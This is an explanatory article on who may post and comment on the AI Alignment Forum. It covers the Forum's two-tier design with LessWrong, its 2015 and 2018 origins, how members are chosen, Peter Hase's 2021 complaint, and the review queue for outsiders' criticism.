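# Who may post and criticize on the AI Alignment Forum

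## What the Alignment Forum is and why it was built with two tiers

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting machines, especially very capable ones, to pursue the goals their developers intended rather than a flawed substitute. It opened in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only invited members can publish there without review.

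The Alignment Forum shares its software, user accounts and database with LessWrong, a larger discussion site with open registration. LessWrong's users write about rationality, philosophy and many other subjects, and the site was already a major venue for arguing about alignment before the Forum existed. The software automatically copies every Forum post and comment to LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Forum only if someone with the power to promote it does so. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), a LessWrong thread that a PhD student started after failing to get into the Forum, one of the site's administrators described the Forum's content as a "strict subset" of LessWrong's.

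The same article can therefore have different comments on the two sites. LessWrong shows every reply, while the Forum shows only members' replies and those from other people that members or administrators have approved.

A stranger would have trouble guessing any of this from the front page, which looks like an ordinary forum's, with posts, authors and scores from readers' votes. In the 2021 thread, users reported that logged-out visitors saw a comment box with a submit button. They learned only after logging in that an administrator had to approve them first, and the message did not mention that they could comment on LessWrong instead. The box was a bug, which the administrator promised to fix. The front page had an FAQ, but one commenter, a member who had read many posts on the site, had never noticed it.

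### The 2015 forum

The idea of a site that anyone can read but only some people can write on goes back to a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, helped build the Alignment Forum's predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, so that this small circle could collaborate in the open and newcomers could find it. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) traces many of the predecessor's early users to the email group and others to LessWrong.

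At first only a few veterans of the mailing list could write there. The organizers opened it to more contributors, in tiers, on 23 March 2015, which is the date Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives for LaVictoire's post. A newcomer signed up with a Facebook account (a crude defence against spam) and could then post a titled link to something on another site, such as a personal blog. Initially only full members could see the link. Once one member liked it, other members could reply, and a second like made it visible to the public. People who had linked to a few good pieces of their own would be invited to become full members, which would let them write posts and comments and like other people's.

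The organizers borrowed the tiers from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, whose founders had advised them. They wanted the public to be able to watch a high-level conversation, with a careful procedure for letting new people into it. That procedure was stricter for outside critics than today's. An outsider's objection stayed out of public view on the site unless two insiders liked it, whereas now it at least appears on LessWrong.

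The 2015 forum restricted subjects as well as people. LaVictoire's list of off-topic subjects included general advances in AI and machine learning, general philosophy of mind, existential risks, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing", unless a contributor applied them directly to something on MIRI's agenda. MIRI had a practical reason for separating the forum from LessWrong. *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the announcement on LessWrong, says that academics whom MIRI had sent to that site wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside the decision theory.

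The list annoyed some potential contributors. One commenter under the announcement found it absurd that a forum about AI safety should rule out artificial intelligence and machine learning, and promised to stay away. In the argument that followed, a critic objected to MIRI's research program. The critic argued that MIRI studied idealized reasoners with unlimited computing power, and that real systems would look nothing like them. Theory and engineering usually advance together, the critic added, so MIRI ought to bring engineers in rather than shut them out. In a long reply, a researcher who worked with MIRI said that an article giving reasons why deep learning can or cannot learn human values would be on topic, but an article about how well deep learning does on standard tasks would not.

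An earlier version of the list excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalize or model mathematically. After a commenter warned that this would encourage formalism for show, the organizers narrowed the exclusion to non-technical philosophizing.

All of this took place on LessWrong. The critics had no standing on the new forum, but they got substantive answers because MIRI's people were also reading the open site. This is only one thread from a time when the field was tiny, but it is an early example of the arrangement the later Forum would depend on, in which specialists talked to each other in one place and argued with outsiders in another close by.

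### The rebuild of 2018

In *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, a post on the old 2015 forum, a user observed that many or even most of the researchers had begun posting on LessWrong instead. The user had hoped the forum would draw in the whole alignment community, not just the people around MIRI. LessWrong also had no way to show only the posts about alignment, so anyone catching up during a break from work had to look through everything else. One commenter disagreed and wanted everybody on LessWrong, where people from different backgrounds would come across each other's interests.

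The LessWrong team put the two-tier design into beta on 10 July 2018. Posts would appear both on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and on a separate site just for alignment work, where only members could comment. The team had spent several months discussing this with the people behind the older forum. The old software was hard to maintain, and MIRI's mathematical approach was now one among several, so it made sense to get researchers from the different camps talking to each other. The team thought these researchers needed a "semi-private" forum.

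Some LessWrong users minded being on the outside of it. The beta gave members' votes and scores their own mark, a Greek omega, which LessWrong displayed next to the ordinary ones. One user hated this "explicit status stratification" and asked the team at least to hide it from those who lacked the mark. (The same user rather liked the prospect of a LessWrong made up of several special-purpose topics.)

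The Alignment Forum fully launched on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, then LessWrong's lead developer, presented it mainly as a way for new people to get involved. He described two efforts: three new series of introductory posts, and a connection to LessWrong through which newcomers could comment on research and get noticed. The new site replaced the old forum and took over its content.

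The founders' larger aim was to do the job of a journal or a conference. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into one of those, but they now thought an online forum more promising because of its "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki reproduces this passage in its entry *AI Alignment Forum*. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), an updated guide to the site, lists more specific advantages: authors publish immediately, readers rate quality by voting, and anyone can link to the result.

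Voting is peer review only in a loose sense, because a vote registers approval or disapproval without reasons. Any detailed scrutiny of a post has to come from the comments, so if the Forum is to serve the purpose of a journal, it matters a great deal who can write comments and who sees them.

Some people in the field no longer think a forum can stand in for a journal. The announcement *An Alignment Journal* describes a dedicated, philanthropically funded journal in preparation. Its editorial board of alignment researchers is meant to take over editorial and strategic authority as the journal grows. The journal's advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who also has a profile on the Alignment Forum.

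### Why not a single open site?

The administrator who answered the complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* said the team had consulted researchers before building the Forum and had found almost all of them unwilling to take part in an open online forum, because nearly every such forum is of low quality. For those researchers, restricted membership was "almost the full value-add". They could expect most of what they found on the site to be worth reading, and they could send colleagues a link to an article without worrying about the comments below it.

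A fully separate members' site would also have met that wish, but the administrator argued that people do not reliably check several sites and that earlier alignment forums had mostly failed for lack of participants. Many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong, so joining the two sites made it easier to keep enough people talking. Shared code and data also saved a small team a lot of engineering and moderation work.

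The evidence for a consensus among researchers is the recollection, some three years later, of someone who runs the site, and it includes no count. Thirty-four invitees also answered a small survey during the beta period. One question was whether the link with LessWrong would lead them to contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3, so the link to an open site put off almost none of them. The question did not test the more important claim, that they would have stayed away from a Forum with no gate. The respondents were also a friendly sample, since they had just been invited to the members' forum and chose to answer.

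The design produced the level of activity the team had hoped for. The same 34 people predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021, almost three years after the Forum launched, the team counted roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or about two posts and nine comments a day (though the totals may include material from the 2015 forum). These came from several hundred researchers, while the team estimated the membership at 50 to 100. Presumably, many of the contributors were non-members whose work someone had promoted.

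### Who runs it

The LessWrong team runs both sites. In 2018 the developers were Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock. Their organization is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that Habryka heads. Its board consists of Habryka and two people he appointed, Daniel Kokotajlo and a long-time LessWrong user who goes by Vaniver. Another user read the bylaws, which appeared to let Habryka dismiss the other two directors. Habryka replied that he had not known this, had meant the directors to be able to fire him, and would look into it.

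*Welcome & FAQ!* also described an "independent board" for the Forum, separate from the company's board, that oversees major decisions. It includes representatives of major alignment organizations and some independent members, but no list of their names appears to be public. The closest available information is a plan from the 2018 launch to appoint one moderator from each of four organizations: OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Each moderator would have the power to invite members. The board may have grown out of that plan, but that is a guess.

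It is also unclear whether the board still meets. After the FAQ came out, a team member wrote in a public comment about renaming the Forum, starting a broader one, or closing it and letting others fill the niche. The team member described these major decisions as the team's own to make and did not mention a board. This is weak evidence, since a passing comment may not describe the whole procedure. But an outsider who feels treated unfairly in the admission process has no named board member to write to, and in practice would have to take it up with the LessWrong team.

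The comment's author also wrote that the team had never intended the Forum as the central place for all alignment discussion. They had wanted there to be at least some public place for it, at a time when nearly everyone in the field shared the same background reading. Yet in the 2021 FAQ the team called the Forum "a single online hub" for researchers and hoped it would serve as the field's archive and library. The difference matters to outsiders because critics may go unread if the field's main library leaves out their work, while exclusion from one venue among several would only be an inconvenience.

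Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who helped with the design, explained in the 2021 thread that the standard for membership had to be very high, and therefore opaque, because it is hard to tell who is suitable. To compensate, the designers tried to "make membership matter as little as possible." They wanted outsiders to feel comfortable writing on LessWrong and the good material to reach the Alignment Forum from there. Demski added that this was obviously not working very well.

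His account doesn't settle whether the gate gets researchers better-informed and more useful objections than an open site would. It also doesn't settle whether the gate narrows the set of recognized critics, meaning the people whose objections the Forum's regular researchers see and treat as needing an answer.

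## How a person becomes a member and what members can do

The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* describes members as the people who can post and comment without review and can promote other people's contributions to the site. Apart from members, only administrators can do these things.

When someone promotes a non-member's post to the Forum, the author keeps control of it and can reply directly to comments on it. Non-members start to earn Forum karma, the site's own score from users' votes, once one of their posts or comments reaches the Forum. From then on, their votes count towards the scores of other people's work there, according to a reply under the AI Alignment Forum launch announcement.

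| Action on the Forum | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a post | Immediately | After review |
| Comment on someone else's post | Immediately | After review |
| Answer comments on one's own post | Immediately | Immediately, once the post is on the Forum |
| Vote in a way that changes Forum scores | Yes | Only after someone has promoted something they wrote |
| Promote other people's work | Yes | No |

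LessWrong publishes a non-member's text immediately, whatever the reviewers decide. The AI Alignment Forum explains this in a notice to users who are not full members.

In the FAQ, the team gave all members the power to move both posts and comments to the Forum. At one point, only a smaller group seems to have been able to move posts. In a LessWrong exchange that appears to date from the Forum's early years, someone on the team listed eight people who could move a non-member's post, including Habryka, Demski and Pace. Other members could only suggest a post, and Vaniver, then the Forum's administrator, usually handled the suggestions. Any member could move a comment, and replying to a comment from the Forum moved it automatically, so a member could bring a critic's objection to the Forum by answering it.

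### Why a member is supposed to be a curator

Much of the public information about membership comes from the 2021 complaint *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* and the replies to it. Habryka, who answered for the team, said that a member is more like a curator than an author, and that most users with posts on the Forum were not members.

His reason was that members can promote articles, so a careless member can let in any number of poor ones by anybody, whereas an author who writes a poor article adds only that one. Habryka said the team gave membership only to people it trusted to make these decisions, and he compared the position to being a journal editor or sitting on a conference committee. If that comparison is right, turning down a good researcher is not much of a judgement on their research, because most people who publish in a journal never edit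 it. The complainant, Peter Hase, called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to state it clearly on the site, which it did in the FAQ that August.

But few members seem to do much curating. One participant in the thread had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear Habryka describe curation as part of the role. Habryka replied that, as far as he could tell, a few users did almost all the curating. He still thought the team had to be careful, since every member could promote a lot of material.

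He is right about the risk, but the software could let a researcher comment directly without letting them promote anyone else's comments. The old list of eight people separated the two powers in this way for posts. The danger of careless promotion is therefore a poor reason to make a competent critic wait for approval, though it is a good reason to choose promoters carefully. To justify the wait, the team has to rely on its other argument, that researchers wanted a site where they could trust the comments as well as the articles.

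### What the team looks for

When the Forum launched in 2018, the team wanted it to host discussion among "the 50-100 people working in the field." The AI Alignment Forum launch FAQ gave the same estimate for the number of members. Both figures are rough, but because they match, a recognized alignment researcher could probably expect to become a member. The team also invited full-time researchers in adjacent fields who wanted to join the discussion to introduce themselves through an application form.

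As of August 2021, working professionally on alignment did not guarantee membership. When the FAQ asked whether such a person should be a member, the team answered "Maybe but not definitely!" Even someone doing really great work might not qualify. The team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see the person's work. It advised candidates to write a lot of good alignment material, post it on LessWrong and take part in discussions there. Administrators watched both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and if members or administrators kept promoting someone's contributions, an offer was "quite possible." The team did not specify how many promotions or excited members this would take.

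A criterion like this depends on what the existing members like. The only public data on that come from the 2018 beta survey, in which invitees also said how often they would want to see various kinds of post if the site published one a day. A score of 5 meant a third of all posts, 4 meant once every week or two, and 3 meant once every month or two. New theoretical research like that done at MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI averaged 4.4, and new machine-learning research averaged 4.2. Good informal discussion of the field's methods and background assumptions, which would include a lot of criticism, averaged 4.1. Discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI averaged 3.3, and typical forecasting of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, averaged 2.2.

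So the invitees wanted to read plenty of arguments about how to do alignment research, and somewhat fewer about its starting points. This is little evidence of whether they would have wanted any particular critic as a fellow member, because a person can enjoy reading an objection every week or two without wanting its author to choose what else appears on the site.

The team expected membership to grow "rarely and slowly", and in 2021 it gave the same range as in 2018, 50 to 100 members. Membership could have doubled within that range, so the unchanged figure does not mean that nobody joined. The team has left the figure in the FAQ since then, but the FAQ is not well maintained. Readers complained in the comments that its list of introductory material was out of date, and a team member agreed and said they had been meaning to update it for a while. There appears to be no newer public count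 of members, and no public announcement of a change to the membership rules between 2024 and 2026, though the practice may have changed without one.

### Promoted comments, familiar names and events

A moderator explained in more practical terms how people became members, again in a LessWrong exchange that appears to date from the Forum's early years. During a transition period, nobody had been paying much attention to promoting posts or adding members. The moderator was about to take on the job, and planned to read a person's comments on Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?"

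A person could pass this test by writing good comments on LessWrong that somebody then promoted to the Forum. They could also get in if the moderator recognized their name from alignment work and thought the work was good, or if they came to an event whose attendees the team thought should be members. Before a blog-writing day at MIRI's summer fellows program, the moderator went through a batch of old applications and approved three or four people.

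One new member asked the moderator why they had been accepted, because other people wanted to know what it took and the member couldn't tell them. The moderator could describe the routes to membership but found it harder to say what made a comment helpful or insightful. Someone in the exchange suggested that the team describe the kind of work it expected, so that would-be members would have something to aim for while moderators continued to use their judgement.

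Someone without connections could try the LessWrong route, given enough time. The other two routes favoured people who already had a reputation among the field's researchers or an invitation to the right event. This is slightly at odds with the team's stated hope that the Forum would also serve people with no professional or social connection to the main institutions, although the team did direct those people to LessWrong.

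The application form was the most visible way to join and probably the least useful. On the form, the team warned that it accepted very few new members and suggested writing on LessWrong instead. Applicants could link to their technical work for the team to consider in future decisions. According to Habryka, the team did not answer applications individually but consulted them when it next decided to invite people, so "information submission" might have been a better name than "application." The form's wording is consistent with this, but an applicant could easily read it and still expect an answer. The moderator's three or four approvals show that an application could eventually succeed if someone read it.

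### The case of Peter Hase

Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of how to understand what machine-learning models are doing and why. He applied through the Forum's website twice in 2020. Nobody replied to the first application, so he included more about his research and doctorate in the second, which also got no reply. Meanwhile, in August, he had begun writing a long review of interpretability papers, and Owen Shen, already a member, joined him.

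In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested publishing the review on LessWrong so the team could promote it from there. Shen and Hase declined because they could use Shen's account to post on the Forum. Hase also had an academic audience in mind and did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought most newcomers would take for a forum about rationality. At some point before April 2021 he applied a third time, explaining that he was collaborating with a member, and again heard nothing.

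A week before they published their review, Shen contacted a moderator again, and Hase learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team decided to admit them. By his estimate, he had first applied about six months earlier. The moderator offered to promote Hase's LessWrong comments on the review and to add him as a co-author. The review, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, went up that April from Shen's account. Hase could not reply directly to comments on the Forum, so Shen handled them, along with corrections and updates.

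A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator said the team would not make Hase a member, and most of his LessWrong posts would end up on the Forum anyway. It then turned out that nobody was in charge of adding members. The moderator was reluctant to decide alone and promised to ask the team, but soon wrote back that they were too busy for a few weeks and that Shen and Hase should try another moderator. Hase wrote his public complaint instead.

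He said the affair did not trouble him much personally, but it worried him that the Forum had in effect been closed to new people for more than six months, and that the moderators might not have seen this as a problem because LessWrong existed. He thought the Forum was losing productive contributors. Many other AI researchers already regarded long-term AI safety as a fringe concern, and he expected them to take it less seriously if they found out. He found it strange to send everyone through LessWrong, since the rationality and AI safety communities are not the same. He also feared that the association could draw AI safety into unrelated political disputes.

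Habryka apologized. He said much of the delay arose because Shen had written to a personal contact on Facebook Messenger, and that moderator had treated the requests as a chat among friends. He added that anyone who used the site's chat button would usually get an answer within a day. This explains the moderator's delay, but not why Hase got no reply to three applications sent through the site's form.

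Hase's trouble with the comments was partly caused by a bug. The software let the main author of a post, but not co-authors, reply on the Forum, and Habryka promised to fix this within the week. If Hase had followed the moderator's suggestion in December to publish the review on LessWrong under his own account, and the team had promoted it, he would have been the main author and could have answered everybody. He went through a member's account instead, which must have seemed safer but made him a co-author who couldn't reply.

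Hase then asked outright whether his record was good enough. Habryka replied that the team had considered him and decided he did not currently meet the bar, although the review was great. He said Hase would probably need more highly relevant papers or really great references, but conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. This was a more direct answer than most applicants got. It meant that Hase was not a member, while a co-author of the same well-received article was.

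Habryka had said the team basically never invited anyone without a long record of good contributions and a lot of trust, and Hase pointed out that this was stricter than anything on the form. To help other applicants too, Hase suggested publishing an acceptance rate or examples of records that had been good enough. He also warned that a membership so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club. Habryka's reply included neither rates nor examples.

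Hase and Habryka also disagreed about trial memberships, which Hase had proposed as a way to keep the bar high while giving newcomers a chance. Habryka said the team had considered trials and found that people with experience of them mostly disliked them. He said trials take a lot of moderators' time, and people hate having something taken away. He recalled internships where he had known from the start that a job offer was unlikely and had still felt angry when none came. Hase understood that reaction but asked whether failing a trial was really worse than never getting one. He suspected that an academic community that won't try people out is either not healthy enough to grow or doesn't want to. Neither cited evidence from a trial on a similar site.

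### Do high standards have to be opaque?

Demski defended opaque standards in a reply to Hase. He expected an open Forum to attract many more poor posts and, especially, poor comments. He admitted he could be wrong, since the comments on LessWrong were pretty good. But he argued that the quality of an open site might hold up for a while and then slip, and somebody would then have to start shutting people out. He thought it much easier to start with a closed site and open it later.

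That is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that high standards have to be opaque. A moderator may recognize an insightful comment without being able to define one, but most of what Hase could not find out was simpler: who made the decision, when they made it, whether they answered applications, and what successful candidates had done. The team could have told him all of this without lowering its standards, and it explained much of it in the FAQ that followed his complaint. Some of the opacity also came from a shortage of staff, since nobody had the job of adding members in 2021 or in the earlier transition period.

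After reading more of the thread, Demski wrote that he had mixed up different senses of "open" and was now fairly persuaded that individuals should have better access to the discussion. He wasn't sure how to provide it without creating too much extra work.

The other half of his defence, that membership need not matter much, holds up reasonably well for people who write articles. They can publish on LessWrong at once, and if someone promotes the article to the Forum, they can answer every comment on it and vote with Forum karma. They mainly lack control over which of their articles appear there. One LessWrong user, in an exchange apparently from before the review queue existed, complained that only one of their posts had reached the Forum while others that seemed more relevant had not. They worried that their Forum profile would give visitors a misleading idea of their work, and were willing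 to apply for full membership to fix this. They would even have preferred to have all their posts removed from the Forum than to leave things as they were. Someone with the power to promote posts replied that they did it "pretty haphazardly", and might never have promoted one they hadn't known about before its publication.

Membership matters more to someone who wants to criticize other people's articles. A member's objection appears under the article immediately, while a non-member's has to wait for a decision, which the team now promises within three days. Until then, people who read only the Forum won't see it. If the reviewers accept the objection, the critic can answer replies to it directly, so only the opening comment is delayed. Each new objection to an article goes through the same process.

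Outsiders also have to know that they can take part. One regular Forum user wrote in the 2021 thread that they hadn't known that LessWrong comments regularly appeared on the Forum. After the review queue opened, a LessWrong user frustrated that decent posts about AI were getting lost on LessWrong complained of being "not even allowed to post" on the Forum. This was not strictly true, since anyone could submit a post for review, but people who believe they can't post are unlikely to submit one.

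Another commenter thought the Forum's threshold was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum, but offered no figures to support this. If the commenter was right, membership would matter little, though not in the way Demski had hoped, because the discussion would have moved to the open site.

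## How an outsider's criticism reaches the Forum

A non-member who wants to criticize an Alignment Forum article can comment on LessWrong's copy of it or use the comment box on the Forum, which has taken non-members' comments for review since August 2021. Either way, the comment first appears on LessWrong, where anyone can read it, vote on it and reply. If the commenter is new to LessWrong, its moderators may check the comment before it appears. At this stage, the comment is not visible on the Forum.

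Every Forum article also exists on LessWrong, so its author may well notice the comment and may answer it there. But even if the author concedes the point, people reading on the Forum won't see the criticism unless the comment is promoted.

### Getting onto the Forum

Any Forum member or administrator can move an outsider's LessWrong comment to the Forum. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Habryka said that relevant, high-quality comments usually moved within a day. He advised anyone whose contribution had not moved by then to ask the team through the site's chat button, and promised a straight answer within 24 hours. He was getting one or two such requests a month and thought he could easily handle ten times as many. Even that would be only ten to twenty requests a month, while the Forum had been gaining about 260 comments a month on average, so asking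 the team could only be a backup.

When a member replies from the Forum to a non-member's comment, the comment automatically moves to the Forum. Around 2019, someone on the LessWrong team had the impression that most non-members' comments got there this way.

If that impression was right, most outsiders' objections that reached the Forum's readers did so because a member had decided to answer them. An objection that members found tedious, or that none of them knew how to answer, was less likely to be promoted to the Forum. Any member could still promote it without replying, even against the wishes of the article's author. The published terms have no rule about whether authors may decide on the promotion of criticism of their own work.

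The review queue is the only route with a deadline. The AI Alignment Forum promises non-members a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the comment. The comment stays on LessWrong either way, and the critic can edit it there.

Administrators decide whether to admit a contribution partly by looking at how people on LessWrong have responded to it. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team explains that a contribution is likely to be a good fit if, for example, several members have discussed it on LessWrong. The team lists no other criteria. According to a short description of the Forum under the FAQ, researchers should be able to trust that everything they read there will interest them, even if some good contributions never get in.

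| What has happened | What LessWrong's readers see | What the Forum's readers see |
|---|---|---|
| The critic comments on LessWrong or submits through the Forum | The comment, open to votes and replies | The article without the comment |
| A member answers on LessWrong only | The comment and the answer | Neither |
| A member answers and marks the answer for the Forum | The comment and the answer | The comment and the answer |
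| A member or administrator promotes the comment | The comment, as before | The comment, with a score from Forum votes only |
| An administrator refuses the comment | The comment, as before | The article without the comment |

A critic with more to say might write a whole post. Members can now move posts to the Forum themselves, which was once left to eight people. One member said in 2021, though, that when they weren't confident enough to decide alone, they still only suggested the post. Critics can also submit their own LessWrong posts for the Forum, but only by writing to the team through the chat button or by email.

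### Once the comment is there

Promotion gives the statistician a right of reply and a vote that counts on the Forum, but her comment's LessWrong score does not carry over. Forum readers see only the score from Forum votes, so a comment with sixty points on LessWrong could show two on the Forum. A reader would have to go to LessWrong to see that many other people had thought it a good objection.

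An outsider's criticism may also get no answer. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* began with a complaint by Vanessa Kosoy, an established alignment researcher. Kosoy and a collaborator known as Diffractor had published a theory of how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of, which had been an open problem for years. After more than five weeks, nobody had commented. The post's writer then looked through about 200 Forum posts for original research that was over two weeks old, had at least 20 points, and had drawn no comments or links on the Forum from anyone but its authors. Enough posts qualified to make a list, though some may have had comments on LessWrong.

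One reader said they had really wanted to look into Kosoy's post, but put it off because of the dense notation and then forgot. A short objection is much easier to read, and whoever wrote the criticized article has an obvious reason to respond. So the statistician probably has a better chance of getting an answer than Kosoy had. Still, readers' approval did not get these researchers an answer on the Forum, and an outsider's comment starts with less approval.

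People in that discussion suggested letting authors flag posts that needed feedback, so the software would keep returning them to the front page, or giving extra karma to anyone who commented on them. Someone asked whether a poor comment was better than none. The list's writer thought it probably was, because a remark that seems obvious to the commenter can be just what a researcher needs. That view is hard to reconcile with the site's restrictions on commenting, which are meant to keep poor comments out.

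### Why outsiders go through LessWrong

The team originally linked the two sites because a separate forum might not attract enough people to keep a discussion going, and because shared software saved work. Hase accepted that these reasons had made sense in 2018 but thought the team should reconsider. He proposed splitting the Forum into two channels, one for members and one for newcomers. Members could then choose the newcomers' best contributions without leaving the Forum, and nobody would have to explain to a colleague why people entered an AI safety forum through a site about rationality.

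Habryka agreed the question was worth revisiting from time to time. He still feared a completely separate Forum would lose critical mass, and he thought LessWrong's culture was healthy for alignment research. But he said the biggest obstacle was probably "just operational capacity." The team was swamped, and he was trying to hire, but he found it hard to manage even the existing staff and to find people he would trust with the job. He wanted a small team dedicated to the Forum, and thought a big change to its relationship with LessWrong was unlikely until he had one.

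The staffing problem is a good explanation of why outsiders' criticism has to go through LessWrong, but it gives no reason to think that this route brings in better criticism. Another participant in the thread worried that it discouraged good critics. They imagined a researcher with little exposure to the community who follows a link to a Forum article, tries to comment, and can't. This researcher would not guess that they should comment on LessWrong, and might find doing so low-status and unlike a real academic discussion. Habryka replied that the team would promote most comments by academics quickly. That would help an academic who commented on LessWrong, but not one who gave up after being unable to comment on the Forum.

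Even if the Forum's administrators misjudge an objection or take a week to read it, it stays public on LessWrong, under a copy of the article it criticizes, where people can link to it. This protects the critic, because in an ordinary moderated comment section readers wouldn't know the objection existed.

### The argument over queues

When Hase complained in 2021, the Forum had no queue, and Habryka did not want one. He said that the people who had told the team about bad experiences with trial memberships had been just as negative about queues.

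A conventional moderation queue hides a comment until a moderator reads it, which can take several days, and the writer gets no votes or replies in the meantime. The problem is worse for a long post, because the writer may spend dozens of hours on it before learning that the site won't publish it. Habryka had heard people give this risk as a main reason for not submitting to journals, so he wanted writers to get some benefit as early as possible. On LessWrong they could publish immediately, get feedback, and treat promotion to the Forum as a bonus. He had concluded from interviews with users that this made people publish sooner and resent it less when the Forum did not take their work.

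He also thought the team did not have enough staff to explain its decisions, because giving feedback on every piece would take two or three full-time people. If the team accepted and rejected people's work without feedback, he expected them to "feel angry and even more powerless" or to demand a justification.

Hase replied that this sounded like the system the Forum already had. He said an outsider who posted on LessWrong did not know whether any member had looked at the post, what members wanted, or what to do if nothing happened. "It's mainly a waiting-and-hoping game from the LW side," he wrote. He wanted to be able to ask for promotion and to find out why if the answer was no.

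He also didn't believe that short explanations would make people angrier. If the team announced that it would give only one sentence, people might grumble about the policy, but they would get what they had been told to expect. Anyone who resented a one-sentence explanation would surely resent getting no explanation even more.

Hase had the stronger argument. Habryka's objections were strong against a queue that keeps work hidden or whose moderators never give reasons, but the team didn't need to build either kind. It could leave the comment on LessWrong, decide by a deadline whether it should also appear on the Forum, and briefly explain the decision.

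Habryka came to agree in the same thread, acknowledging that some people saw very little reward in posting on LessWrong. He said the existing arrangement was worse for them than a normal submission system, because they did all the work up front and had less certainty about the outcome and less recourse. He called Hase a good representative of these users and said the team needed to think harder about their experience.

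Habryka then sketched a trial in which non-members could submit posts and comments through buttons on the Forum. A small box would explain that the submission would go live on LessWrong immediately and that an administrator would decide within three business days whether to accept it to the Forum. The site would take the writer to the LessWrong version, where a badge visible only to them would read "awaiting AI Alignment Forum review." Habryka thought the team could probably keep up, but said he would undo the change if it could not. He also considered publishing submissions on both sites or on neither, but decided that would be messy.

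The team announced the queue in August 2021 on nearly the same terms, with a limit of three days instead of three business days. One commenter had suggested that members share the reviewing, as experienced users do on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, because it would be faster and easier to scale. Habryka preferred to keep reviewing within the team until it understood what could go wrong, and thought that opening it to members might make sense a few months later. According to the FAQ, administrators still make the decisions.

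### Where promotion fails

The queue helps critics who know to use it. Someone who only comments on LessWrong still depends on a member or administrator noticing the comment, and Habryka acknowledged that a few users did almost all the promoting. A good objection could go unpromoted because those users were on holiday or didn't follow the subject.

A critic whose post doesn't reach the Forum can't tell whether it was rejected or overlooked. The LessWrong user who complained that only one of their posts had reached the Forum asked whether every moderator had looked at a post and decided that it didn't belong, or whether they had been too busy or the title had put them off opening it. Someone on the Forum's side replied that it had more likely been missed. A writer who assumes it was rejected may conclude that the field's researchers have considered the argument and found it worthless.

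Outside critics probably also suffered during the periods when nobody was managing promotion or adding members, because there were fewer members who might see a comment on LessWrong and move it to the Forum.

The faulty comment box that misled logged-out visitors could also make them lose their comments. If someone wrote a comment, pressed submit and then logged in with a non-member's account, the box disappeared, with no obvious way to get the text back. Habryka called this "a terrible experience." The team had introduced the bug while changing how LessWrong saved unfinished comments, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Presumably some of those visitors had written criticism and did not write it again.

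Steven Byrnes, a researcher who published on the Forum, wanted to end some of his articles with a line inviting readers to email him or comment on LessWrong. But he believed that the Forum's software turned links to LessWrong into links to the Forum, which would have sent readers back to the page where they couldn't comment. He thought he would have to disguise the address with a link shortener, though he hadn't tried it yet.

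Some insiders did not understand the system either. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was one of the eight people who, around 2019, could move posts to the Forum. He wrote in the 2021 thread that until then he would not have described posting on LessWrong as "submitting" to the Forum, because he hadn't thought anyone was making a considered decision about what to promote. If he did not see it as a submission process, a statistician from outside the field was unlikely to.

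The participants disagreed about who was to blame for the confusion. One argued that the FAQ was permanently on the front page, so anyone who was confused and hadn't read it was at fault. Others replied that people don't read manuals, and that someone who has misunderstood a site often doesn't realize there is anything to look up. They wanted the software to explain the process when someone tried to comment. That was the better approach, and the team adopted it with the queue, so non-members now get an explanation before they submit.

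### Does the queue still work?

In August 2026, the AI Alignment Forum was still offering non-members the same terms.

*AF Non Member Submission Success*, by Ruben Bloom, is the confirmation that people see after they submit something. The first version mentioned the three-day limit and the copy on LessWrong, but not how to check on a submission. The team's later version directs people to their profile page, which lists any submissions still waiting for a decision.

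It is harder to find out whether administrators keep to the three days. Habryka had said he would withdraw the queue if the team couldn't handle it, and it has lasted five years, which is some evidence that the team has coped. But the same team left an outdated reading list in the FAQ long after agreeing that it needed work, so the three-day promise could still be posted even if the team no longer keeps it.

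There appear to be no public figures on how many comments and posts non-members submit, how many the administrators accept, or how long they take to decide. Outsiders would struggle to compile them. A count of non-members' comments on the Forum would include both those accepted from the queue and those that a member promoted or answered. Refusals would also be hard to count, because refused comments stay on LessWrong among comments never submitted to the Forum.

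## How LessWrong filters criticism first

An outsider's comment has to be on LessWrong before anyone can promote it to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong has its own rules about who can write, how often, and under whose articles.

### A newcomer's first comment

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but a moderator checks a new user's first post or comment before it goes live. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) defines "approved" users as those whose writing goes live without further review. People who have never posted or commented are not approved, nor are a smaller number who have. So the Forum's promise that submissions appear on LessWrong immediately presumably doesn't cover someone who has just opened an account to dispute an article.

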